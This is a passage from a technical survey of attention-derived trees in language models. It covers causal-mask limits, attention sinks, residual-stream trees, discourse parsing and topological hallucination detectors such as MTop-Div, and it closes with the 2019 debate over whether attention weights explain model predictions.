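Syntactic heads may matter more while a model is learning. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) manipulated syntactic attention during the pretraining of masked language models. They report that grammatical abilities don't develop without it, though briefly suppressing it improved the models. Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's subject heads could be left over from an earlier stage of training, but they couldn't test this because no intermediate versions of GPT-2 are public.

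## Causal language models, where each token picks one earlier token

GPT-2, whose subject heads Timkey and Linzen altered, is a causal model, like most current models that generate text. Its tokens can't attend to later ones, so the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm has no cycles to resolve, and the best tree can be found by choosing an earlier token separately for each token after the first.

### One choice per token

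Under attended-as-parent, a token's parent must come earlier in the text. The first token has no earlier token, so it must be the root. Every other token needs exactly one earlier parent, and any set of such choices forms a valid tree, because following parents always leads back to the first token. Each token's parent can therefore be chosen independently, and the heaviest tree puts each token under the earlier token it attends to most.

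Sakajo and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 of *StructLens* that choosing the highest-scoring earlier token as each token's parent gives a maximum spanning tree. They state it for similarity scores between vectors, but the proof uses only the rule that a parent must come before its child, so it holds for attention weights too. A text of n tokens has (n−1)! possible trees under this rule. For 20 tokens that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ trees, and one pass through the matrix finds the one with the highest total weight.

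Several complications of the general algorithm disappear. Only the order of the weights within a row matters, so adding the link weights and multiplying them give the same tree, and neither the temperature nor rescaling a row changes it. A link's lead over the best tree without it is the gap between the two largest weights in its row, leaving out the token's weight on itself. Link probabilities also become simple. The Laplacian has zeros above its diagonal, its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, and the probability that token i goes under token j is

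A(i, j) / (1 − A(i, i))

Under attender-as-parent, the last token has no later token to be its parent, so it must be the root. Every other token goes under the later token that attends to it most. These choices are again independent, so maximizing the sum of the weights still gives the same tree as maximizing their product. But the candidate weights for each token now come from different rows, so changing the temperature or rescaling rows can change the tree.

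This convention also favours nearby parents, because later tokens divide their attention among more candidates. If every token spread its attention evenly, the 10th token would give 0.10 to each token it can see and the 100th only 0.01.

### The cost for grammar

The mask determines which token is the root, regardless of grammar. In the gold tree for "the cat chased mice", "chased" is the root, "cat" and "mice" depend on it, and "the" depends on "cat". With attended-as-parent, "the" has to be the root and "cat" can only go under "the". Only "mice" can be attached correctly, whatever the weights are, so the UAS can't exceed 25%. With attender-as-parent, "the" and "cat" can have their correct parents, but "mice" has to be the root, which limits the UAS to 50%.

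Ignoring link direction raises these ceilings but does not remove them. An attended-as-parent tree can recover at most one gold link for each word that has a gold link to an earlier word. In "the big cat slept", both "the" and "big" link to "cat", but "cat" can have only one of them as its parent, so the tree recovers at most two of the three gold links. An attender-as-parent tree can recover all three, but it loses links where one word has several dependents after it.

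A low score for a causal model's head may therefore partly reflect the mask. Anyone comparing such trees with gold trees can first calculate the highest score possible under the mask for each sentence and report it next to the branching baseline.

### The first token as a hub

Many causal models place a start token in front of the text, and this token is often an attention sink. In the following invented matrix, S is the start token. Each word also has an attention weight of 0.10 on itself, and S can attend only to itself.

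| Attending token | S | the | cat | chased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| cat | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | – |
| chased | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | – |
| mice | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

When the attended token is the parent, all four words attach to S, forming a star that doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If we delete S, "cat" attaches to "the", "chased" to "cat" and "mice" to "chased". This chain has a UUAS of 100%, but so does the baseline that links adjacent words.

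The share of attention a tree keeps is a poor guide here. The words' attention to other tokens totals 3.60. The star keeps 2.40 of this, or 67%, while the three links of the chain keep only 28%. By this measure, the star is a much better summary, even though it contains no information about the words.

With attender-as-parent, "mice" is the root, followed by "chased", "cat", "the" and finally S. The start token is always a leaf under this convention, because it attends to no other token. This sink dominates the tree under the opposite convention, but removing it here doesn't affect the links among the words.

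### Why models attend to the first token

Each row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural place for this attention because every later token can attend to it and its own vector never takes in anything from other tokens.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and over many layers or long texts the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound grows with the attention weights along all the paths between the two tokens through the layers. Weight on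 the first token is not available to those paths, so a sink reduces how much changes spread.

They checked this in Google's Gemma 7B by replacing a single word, for example "greatest" with "best", and tracking how much the vectors changed. The change spread much further when they left out the start token. This isn't a clean test of the sink's function, because the model may work badly in general without a token it relies on.

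A head in the first layer of the same model shows more directly what a sink can do. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector in the example and the start token has the smallest, so attending to the start token adds very little to the current token's vector, much like the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues suspected in BERT. An attention tree would show an ordinary link in both cases.

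The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths. They also measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. These models also differ in depth and number of heads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

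If a head gives the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average over a long text, more than 60% of the tokens must give the first token over half of their attention. The attended-as-parent tree attaches all of these tokens directly to the first token. By those figures, nearly four fifths of the heads in the largest Llama model would produce a tree close to a star.

However, the sink may not always be idle. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis according to which the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the model's output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a similar disagreement over whether the sink is a null position or stores information for the model to retrieve later, and a star-shaped tree is consistent with both views.

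### Removing the sink from the tree or from the model

The simplest remedy is to delete the first token's row and column from the finished matrix, as earlier studies did with BERT's markers. The whole tree then depends on the small share of the head's attention that remains, as it did in those studies.

Running a model without its start token can badly impair it, so the resulting attention matrices may not reflect how the model normally works. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start token always in first position, then left it out at test time. The share of heads giving the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.3 fell from 91% to 0.05%, but the model's prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

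They also trained a model without a fixed start token. In 65% of its heads, it formed a sink on whichever token came first. The sink in such a model can be an ordinary word, and deleting it then removes a word that belongs in the tree.

Some newer architectures weaken the sink itself. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate after the attention operation eliminates sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. The head's output for token i becomes

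gᵢ ⊙ Σⱼ A(i, j) vⱼ

where the gate gᵢ consists of values between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token's own vector, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. A head can then switch itself off with a gate near zero and doesn't need a sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite the main result: the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in the 15-billion-parameter model. When all heads shared one gate, 30.1% remained. In their own models, gating didn't have this effect, but with about a million parameters those models may be too small for it to appear.

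*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that gating changes neither the causal mask nor the softmax normalisation, so each token still picks one earlier token. The trees should contain fewer stars, but they become misleading in another way because the gate is not part of the attention matrix. A head with a gate near zero adds almost nothing to the token's vector but still gives a tree with varied links, whereas a star is at least a sign that the head may be inactive. Multiplying each row by the size of its gate wouldn't help with attended-as-parent, since the largest weight in a row stays the largest.

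Other designs omit most of the attention matrices. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, use a form of linear attention that keeps a running state of fixed size instead of softmax weights for every pair of tokens. Only the other 24 layers have the attention matrices these trees require.

Deleting the first token also fails in diffusion language models, which don't have to work from left to right. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the attention sinks in these models move and often fall on mask tokens or white space, so there is no fixed column to delete.

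### Scoring heads without building a tree

Researchers can avoid the ceilings that the mask imposes by not building a tree at all. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted a score that Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had used for masked models. It takes three steps:

1. For each head and each word, find the other word with the heaviest link to or from it, and treat that word as the parent.
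2. For each grammatical relation, keep the head that finds the correct parent most often.
3. Average the accuracy of these heads, giving more weight to relations that occur more often.

In the example without S, the first step puts "the" under "cat", which attends to "the", and puts "mice" under "chased", which "mice" attends to. Both are correct, and neither of the two tree conventions could get both right. But the weights in the two directions aren't on the same scale. With 1,024 tokens of context, the 10th token gives an average weight of about 0.1 to each token it can attend to, but receives only about 0.002 from each later token. Aoyama and Wilcox found that correcting for this made little difference.

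The reported UAS isn't the score of a tree, because it combines many heads and the chosen links can form cycles. It also isn't compared with a word-order baseline, so part of a high score could come from heads that attend to neighbouring words.

They tracked the score as models trained. They used their own GPT-2 models, which had at most two layers, and three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The Pythia family has published checkpoints from early in training. The score rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million training tokens in a two-layer GPT-2 model, and at around 512 million in the Pythia models. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, improved soon afterwards.

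Timing alone doesn't show that the attention patterns help. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore trained two-layer models with a penalty on attention between words that a parser had linked:

loss = prediction loss + λ · (total attention between linked words)

At λ = 0.001, the attention score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and at λ = 0.01 it hardly rose at all. The unpenalised model did best on BLiMP, and the one with λ = 0.01 did worst. This is better evidence than a match between trees because it comes from changing the attention and observing the effect. But grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty may have harmed the model partly by making it harder to use nearby words of any kind.

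Aoyama and Wilcox mainly wanted to explain why a model's predictions fit human reading times best early in training and then fit them less well. In three of the four collections of reading times, the fit was best at roughly the time the attention score jumped. Penalising syntactic attention tended to give a better fit at the end of training. But when they disabled one head at a time, they couldn't attribute the decline to specialised heads. They calculated 200 correlations between how specialised the heads were, in syntax or in copying earlier text, and how much disabling them changed the fit. None was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

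### Trees from distances between vectors

*StructLens* applies the one-choice rule to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. If hᵢ is this vector for token i after a given layer, the similarity of two tokens is

W(i, j) = 1 / (1 + ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖)

Sakajo and colleagues put each token under the most similar earlier token, which gives one tree per layer. The trees don't show how information moved between tokens.

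Sakajo and colleagues chose to ban later parents; the scores don't require it, because distances have no direction. The ban can change which tokens are linked. If the third token's vector lies midway between those of the first two, the heaviest unrestricted tree links both of them to the third. With the ban, the second token must have the first as its parent, and the third links to only one of them. Sakajo and colleagues acknowledge that the ban limits what the trees can show, for example about the root.

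Two ratios measure whether tokens that are close in the text are also close in the tree, without scoring the tree against grammar. A connected group of k tokens in the tree is contiguous if its tokens form an unbroken stretch of text. The *contiguous subtree ratio* is the share of connected groups of k tokens that are contiguous, and the *contiguous token ratio* is the share of tokens in at least one contiguous group. For a chain of seven tokens in text order, both ratios are 1. A star around the first of seven tokens has 20 connected groups of four, but only one is contiguous, so the ratios are 1/20 and 4/7.

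The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test and 100 news summarisation tasks. With groups of four tokens, both ratios rose from the lowest layers to about the middle of the network and then fell. Groups of three and five gave similar curves.

A control experiment tested whether the contiguous groups were just an effect of position. It kept the start token in place and shuffled the rest of the input, either as single tokens or as short runs of words. Contiguous groups became less common as the shuffled pieces became smaller, so the pattern depends on natural word order. But shuffling destroys grammar, meaning and common phrases together, so the test doesn't show which of them matters.

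Examples from a single news task illustrate what the trees link. In layers 2 and 3 of Llama, one branch connects repeated mentions of "Philadelphia". In layers 4 to 16, a branch follows the opening words "You are given several news" in order. From layer 18 to the last layer, one connects mentions of "police". These branches are consistent with the rise and fall of the ratios, but they are selected examples.

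Sakajo and colleagues built trees at seven checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to see when the pattern develops. The checkpoints ranged from 1,000 training steps to shortly after the main training phase of about 929,000 steps. Small contiguous groups appeared earlier and spread over much of the text, while larger ones later became common in the middle layers. At layer 18, the subtree ratio for groups of five rose sharply between steps 500,000 and 928,646, while MMLU accuracy improved less.

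Another way to use the trees is to compare layers by counting the parent links that differ between them. For one MMLU question in Llama, this comparison divides the network into layers 0 to 3, 4 to 17 and 18 to 32, where layer 0 is the input. The model's intermediate predictions also start to be answer letters at layer 18.

As a practical test, the team removed about 10% of the layers from instruction-tuned versions of both models. They chose the layers that seemed to change the least from the layer before, and judged that change with and without trees. The scores below are averages over six tasks in English and Chinese.

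| Measure of change | Llama layers removed | Llama score | Qwen layers removed | Qwen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | – | 53.8 | – | 60.8 |
| Cosine similarity, no tree | 24–27 | 45.7 | 15–17 | 45.3 |
| Centered kernel alignment, no tree | 24–26, 31 | 37.0 | 4, 25, 27 | 45.8 |
| Vectors averaged along the tree | 23–26 | 50.1 | 13–15 | 45.2 |
| Tree edit distance | 23, 24, 26, 27 | 45.8 | 13, 16, 17 | 43.0 |
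| Different parent links | 23–26 | 50.1 | 14–16 | 43.7 |

For Llama, two of the tree measures beat cosine similarity by 4.4 points, but the whole gain comes from removing layer 23 instead of layer 27. More than half of the gain comes from one task, the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 43.0% for cosine similarity. For Qwen, no tree measure has a higher average than cosine similarity. Sakajo and colleagues describe the pruning results as inconsistent across models and data sets.

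### Comparing languages by the shape of their trees

In June 2026, members of the same team used these trees to compare languages in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026). They took 997 sentences with translations and built a tree for each version at each layer. They calculated the tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one tree into the other, and divided it by the number of tokens in the longer version. They compared only the shapes of the trees, ignoring which word stood at each node.

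In the multilingual models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, the trees for German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were about equally close to the English ones, despite large differences in grammar. Trees for Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw, which the team classes as low-resource (with little text available for training), were further from the English ones. Of these three languages, Aranese is the most similar to English, and its trees were the closest. In Olmo 3 7B, whose training text is mainly English, the distance from English was about the same for all seven languages.

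Comparing average vectors doesn't reveal this division. In the middle layers of the two multilingual models, the average vector of an English sentence and that of its translation had a cosine similarity close to 0.9 for every language. The trees record differences between the tokens of a sentence, and averaging removes those differences.

Further training on Japanese text changed Qwen 3 8B's trees for Japanese sentences more than its trees for English or Chinese ones. The distance between the Japanese and English trees stayed about the same.

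Sentence length may explain part of the gap between the language groups. The multilingual models split text in the three low-resource languages into more tokens, and turning a small tree into a larger one requires at least one insertion per extra token. If a sentence has 30 tokens in English and 60 in Guarani, the distance is at least 30/60 = 0.5 even after dividing by the longer length, whatever the shapes of the trees. A fairer test would compare the measured distance with the minimum set by the two lengths.

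## Uses outside grammar: discourse trees and hallucination scores

Attention trees can also cover whole documents and conversations, with clauses or utterances as the nodes. Some studies use only a tree's total weight, mostly to predict whether a model's answer is wrong.

### From tokens to clauses

A discourse tree shows how the parts of a text depend on each other. In "I stayed at home because it was raining", the second clause gives a reason for the first and so depends on it. Annotated discourse trees are scarce, and the most commonly used collection has about 22,000 units, most of them clauses. Researchers would therefore like to get the trees from models trained without such annotation.

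An ordinary attention matrix has one row per token, so the analyst first has to turn it into a smaller matrix with one row per unit. The usual way is to average all the weights from the tokens of unit I to the tokens of unit J:

U(I, J) = (1 / |I||J|) Σᵢ∈I Σⱼ∈J A(i, j)

where |I| and |J| are the numbers of tokens in the two units. This treats long units differently from the way BERT studies merge the pieces of a word, where the columns are summed. Suppose each token of an utterance gives 0.50 of its attention to an earlier utterance of ten tokens and 0.30 to another of two tokens. The averages are 0.05 and 0.15, so the short utterance becomes the parent. If we summed the columns, the long one would.

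### Discourse trees from a summariser

Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021) didn't need this step in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*. Their models summarize news articles by choosing the most important clauses or sentences. BERT first turns each clause into a single vector, and a second transformer works on these vectors, so its attention is already between clauses.

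They averaged the heads of each layer and compared three ways of building a tree:

- CKY builds a tree of nested spans, from single clauses up to the whole document. It prefers to join neighbouring spans that attend strongly to each other.
- Eisner's algorithm finds the heaviest dependency tree without crossing links.
- Chu-Liu-Edmonds does the same but allows links to cross.

In the Chu-Liu-Edmonds trees, the parent is the attended clause, and the root is the clause that receives the most total attention. The root therefore comes from the attention matrix, whereas most of the grammar studies took it from the annotation.

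The gold trees came from Wall Street Journal articles (RST-DT), home-repair instructions (Instruction-DT) and a collection covering eight genres (GUM). The table gives the scores for the second layer of a model with six layers of eight heads, followed by the average score for random matrices. CKY's score is the share of matching spans, and the other two scores are UAS.

| Tree builder | RST-DT (%) | Instruction-DT (%) | GUM (%) |
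|---|---|---|---|
| CKY | 60.8 (random 58.6) | 61.2 (59.5) | 59.3 (57.5) |
| Eisner | 20.5 (11.2) | 19.5 (13.1) | 15.8 (10.4) |
| Chu-Liu-Edmonds | 17.3 (1.7) | 15.9 (2.9) | 13.1 (0.9) |

Attention improves the CKY trees by only about two points but improves the dependency trees much more. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the summarisation task, because summarising requires judging importance and a dependency tree places the more important clause above the less important one.

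The tree builder contributes to the score even when its input is random. Eisner's algorithm gets 11.2% from random numbers on RST-DT, over six times as much as Chu-Liu-Edmonds. Its trees have no crossing links, so they contain more links between neighbours, and 53% of the gold links join neighbouring clauses. Forcing each sentence to form its own subtree raises the random Chu-Liu-Edmonds score to 18.7%. Under the same constraint, the attention trees score 28.5% in the second layer but 16.1% in the first, which is worse than random.

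One head scores much better than the averages. It reaches 34.5% on GUM without the sentence rule and is the best of the 48 heads on all three collections, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. A single head also stands out each time the team retrains the model from a different starting point, although its position changes.

Random matrices are still an easy baseline to beat. Xiao and colleagues report that 53% of the gold links in GUM join neighbouring clauses. A chain that makes each clause the parent of the next recovers some of these links and the reverse chain recovers the rest, so one of the two must score about 27% or more. That is well above the averaged layer and not far below the best head.

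The best head finds some correct links between clauses that aren't neighbours, which a chain can't do. On GUM, 40% of its links join neighbours, but 78% of its correct links do. Given its overall score, about two thirds of its neighbour links and about one in eight of its longer links are correct. The rate for longer links is low, but a random guess would be right only about 1% of the time, because a GUM document has 107 clauses on average. The trees are much deeper than the gold trees, with an average height of about 26 links on RST-DT instead of 8.

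### Dialogues and the ban on crossing links

*Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (Li, Huber and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to STAC, a collection of chats between players of an online game. It used BART, an encoder-decoder model, and averaged the token weights in each of the encoder's 192 heads as described above.

BART's encoder can attend in both directions, but a speaker can't respond to something nobody has said yet. Li and colleagues therefore set all backward links to zero, so every utterance except the first gets an earlier one as its parent. In a causal language model, the same restriction allows each token's parent to be chosen independently, but Li and colleagues build their trees with Eisner's algorithm, which chooses the parents jointly.

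Suppose there are four utterances, with the second under the first. The third could go under the first (weight 0.30) or the second (0.20). The fourth could go under the first (0.25), the second (0.30) or the third (0.15). Choosing the highest weight for each would put the third under the first and the fourth under the second, for a total of 0.60. Eisner's algorithm rejects this pair because the links cross when drawn above the text. The best permitted tree puts both utterances under the first, for a total of 0.55, so the link chosen for the third keeps the fourth from its highest-weighted parent.

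The other problem is finding a good head without gold trees. Li and colleagues use the average weight of the links in a head's tree, a measure they call dependency attention support. They pick the head with the highest support, either over all dialogues or separately for each one. Alternatively, they pick the head that scores best on 10, 30 or 50 annotated dialogues.

They also trained a copy of BART to put shuffled utterances from STAC back in order, a task that requires no discourse annotation. The F1 scores below are calculated over links instead of phrases.

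| How the head is chosen | BART (F1, %) | BART trained on ordering (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest links over all dialogues | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Heaviest links in each dialogue | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Best on 10 annotated dialogues | 57.0 | 57.1 |
| Best on 50 annotated dialogues | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Best on the test dialogues | 57.6 | 59.5 |

The baseline, which attaches every utterance to the previous one, scores 56.8%, and the best parser trained on annotated dialogues scores 73.8%. The best attention trees beat the baseline by 0.4 points without annotation, or about five links in the whole test set, and by 2.5 points with 50 annotated dialogues.

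Part of the shortfall arises because some utterances in STAC have several parents and some gold links cross. On the 48 test dialogues whose gold trees have neither complication, the baseline scores 62.0%, while the attention trees score 68.1% with 50 annotated dialogues and 61.6% with 10. On the full test set, the model trained on ordering finds about 20% of the gold links between non-adjacent utterances, and 44% of the non-adjacent links it proposes are correct.

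The heaviest trees came from heads in the top 10% but not from the best head, so a tree's weight is a rough guide to its quality. A tree can also be heavy for a trivial reason, since a head that attends sharply to the previous utterance produces a heavy chain.

### Topological features of attention

A tree's weight can also serve as a measurement without a gold tree to compare it with. This use grew out of topological data analysis, which describes the shape of data by counting features such as separate pieces and loops. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) were, as far as they know, the first to apply this analysis to attention. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, they used it to try to tell machine-written text from human text.

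If we keep only the links above some threshold, the graph depends on the threshold we chose. Topological data analysis avoids this choice by trying all thresholds and recording where each feature appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). The list of intervals from birth to death is called a barcode. A long interval means that the feature persists over many thresholds, while a short one may be noise.

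Kushnareva and colleagues ran texts through BERT, computed such features for every head and trained a linear classifier on them. Using counts of pieces, edges and cycles at fixed thresholds, the classifier was 86.9% accurate at separating web text from the output of the smallest GPT-2 model. A classifier that used word counts reached 68.1%, and a BERT trained in full for the task reached 88.7%. On product reviews and news articles, accuracy with the same features was only 59.6% and 63.0% (guessing gives 50%), but the fully trained BERT also reached only about 60% and 63%.

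Another of their features is the total length of the intervals for connected components, which equals the length of a spanning tree under a suitable definition of distance.

### A spanning forest as a hallucination score

Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, use that equality to detect hallucinations, which here means answers that the text in the prompt doesn't support. (The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 has the title *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*.) Their score, MTop-Div, measures how loosely a response is connected to its prompt in one attention head:

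1. Turn each attention weight into a distance, d(i, j) = 1 − A(i, j), so that strongly linked tokens are close together. The models are causal, so the distance needs no direction.
2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero.
3. Find the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. The score is the total length of these links.

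The links form a minimum spanning forest, with each tree attached to one prompt token. Merging all the prompt tokens into one node gives a minimum spanning tree of the same length.

Adding the links one by one, from shortest to longest, shows the connection with barcodes. At distance 0, the prompt is one connected piece and each response token is a separate piece. Whenever a new link joins two pieces, one of them disappears, and its interval runs from 0 to the length of that link. A link within a single piece only closes a loop and ends no interval. Kruskal's algorithm for undirected trees also considers links from shortest to longest and keeps exactly those that join two pieces. The intervals therefore have the same lengths as the links in the forest, so their sums are equal. Topologists call separate pieces 0-dimensional features, hence "0-dimensional persistence".

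Suppose a prompt contains P1 and P2, the response contains R1 and R2, and any distances not in this table are longer.

| Link | Distance | Effect | Length added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2–R1 | 0.2 | Joins the two response tokens | 0.2 |
| R1–P1 | 0.3 | Joins both of them to the prompt | 0.3 |
| R2–P2 | 0.6 | Closes a loop | 0 |

The forest has a length of 0.5. (The numbers are chosen for simple arithmetic. In a real head, R2 couldn't give 0.8 of its attention to R1 and 0.4 to P2, because a row adds up to 1.)

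The forest has one link per response token, so the score equals the number of response tokens minus the total attention on those links. In the example, this is 2 − (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.5. MTop-Div is therefore the weight of an undirected attention tree, with the prompt merged into one node and the scale reversed.

### How well the score detects hallucinations

Bazarova and colleagues found that hallucinated answers tend to have higher values in certain heads. Their detector, TOHA, uses 100 labelled answers to choose at most ten heads. They compared it with eight other detectors on five models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

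On all of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with labelled hallucinations, TOHA's AUC was 0.70 for Llama 2 7B and 0.80 for Llama 2 13B. These figures should be compared with a baseline because the collection mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that the 13B model hallucinated in 95% of its descriptions of structured data, 40% of its answers to questions and 31% of its summaries. If the three tasks are equally common, ranking the answers by task alone gives an AUC of about 0.69 for the 7B model and 0.79 for the 13B model. The same paper reports 0.71 and 0.81 for what it calls a naïve classifier.

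TOHA's scores on the mixed collection could therefore come largely from differences between the tasks. Later detectors have also scored higher. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports AUCs above 0.80 for both models, using features extracted from the models' internal vectors.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They computed MTop-Div for four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and trained a logistic regression on the values, instead of choosing a few heads as TOHA does. They tested each data set separately, so a mixture of tasks can't explain the results. The AUC ranged from 0.735 to 0.881, which confirms that the score carries information about errors.

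They ran the same test with the lookback ratio, which doesn't use a tree. The ratio compares a response token's average attention to earlier response tokens with its average attention to prompt tokens. The four-model averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Data set | Type of question | MTop-Div (AUC) | Lookback ratio (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual | 0.858 | 0.849 |
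| HaluEvalQA | Factual | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.819 | 0.834 |
| UMWP | Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.833 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| NQ-Open | Factual | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| SQuADv2 | About a given passage | 0.775 | 0.773 |

Over all seven data sets, both average 0.81. For this purpose, the spanning forest seems to add nothing to a simple comparison of averages.

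Binkowski and colleagues propose an even simpler signal, the average attention a token receives from later tokens. Using the highest of these values in each head, they got the best AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and data set, though mostly by a point or two. MTop-Div was best in two.

### A useful weight with uninformative links

MTop-Div is based on the idea that a supported answer should be closely tied to the prompt. In the independent test, however, it did best on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and worst on SQuADv2, where the prompt contains the relevant passage. The data sets differ in other ways too, but the score evidently predicts errors even when the prompt has no passage to support the answer.

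Attention sinks are another possible explanation. The first token belongs to the prompt, so if every response token places 0.9 of its attention on it, the score is at most 0.1 per response token, whatever the prompt and answer are about. Binkowski and colleagues say that sinks are likely to appear in the forest for this reason, and note that Bazarova and colleagues also observed this. They don't claim that sinks cause hallucinations. Their own signal is a correlation, and they suggest testing it by changing how the sinks form.

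The forest can even connect an earlier response token to the prompt only through a later one. Suppose R1 gives 0.10 of its attention to P1 and the rest to itself, while R2 gives 0.50 to R1, 0.40 to P2 and 0.10 to itself. The shortest forest links R2 to R1 (length 0.5) and R2 to P2 (length 0.6), for a total of 1.1. R1 is then connected to the prompt only through R2, although the model computed R1's vector without information from R2. Linking each response token to the earlier token it attends to most would avoid this, but the total length would be 1.4.

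None of this makes the score a worse detector, because detection only requires that the total length differ between correct and incorrect answers. But two forests with entirely different links can have the same length, so a good AUC is evidence that the attention matrix contains a signal about errors, not that the links explain how the errors arise.

Detectors that extend the score also move further from the tree. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of measurement to predict whether generated code will pass its tests. One of its authors also worked on MTop-Div, so this is not independent confirmation. *CodeTD* adds loops and the attention that tokens give themselves, and trains a classifier on the values from every head. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, its AUC was 0.86, 0.81 and 0.69 on three sets of programming problems, compared with 0.82, 0.78 and 0.68 for the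 best other method on each. *HalluZig* tracks how the graph's topology changes from layer to layer, and did clearly better than a version that analysed each layer separately.

*CodeTD* first defines a high score as a sign that the program is poorly connected to the prompt, but later says that a low score indicates this. The contradiction doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier learns from the test results which scores go with correct code.

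## Whether the tree's edges show what the model computes

An attention tree can support three claims. The first is that it describes the attention weights, which is true by construction because the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm always finds the heaviest tree. The second is that it matches a human analysis of the sentence, which UAS and UUAS measure. The third and most ambitious is that its edges show what the model's output depends on. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows this correctly.

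Testing a tree's faithfulness requires intervening in the model, because comparing the tree with a gold tree doesn't show whether the model uses its edges. A head could reproduce the gold tree of every sentence even if the rest of the network did not use its output. A tree with a low UAS could also be faithful. Jian and Reddy note that a strong link may come from two words that refer to the same thing or have similar meanings, and a model may well use such links. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, point out that even a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation, if the explanation identifies what led the model to that answer.

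### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output, but none of the models they tested was a transformer. Most were recurrent networks that classify texts. Such a network reads the text word by word, usually in both directions, and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer then averages these vectors using one list of weights for the whole text, so there is no matrix from which to build a tree.

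In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked words by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. For the recurrent models, the average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the data set and the class, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction.

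"Attention is not Explanation" also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. For many texts, it found weights that were nearly the opposite of the originals. One negative film review got the same prediction when the attention moved from "waste" to "was". The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telltale words decide the positive cases.

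Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more, but in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. They then ranked the weights by attention or by gradient and removed them one after another until the prediction changed. Sixteen of the models combined information from several words before the attention layer. In ten of these, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

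Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights for one text at a time doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

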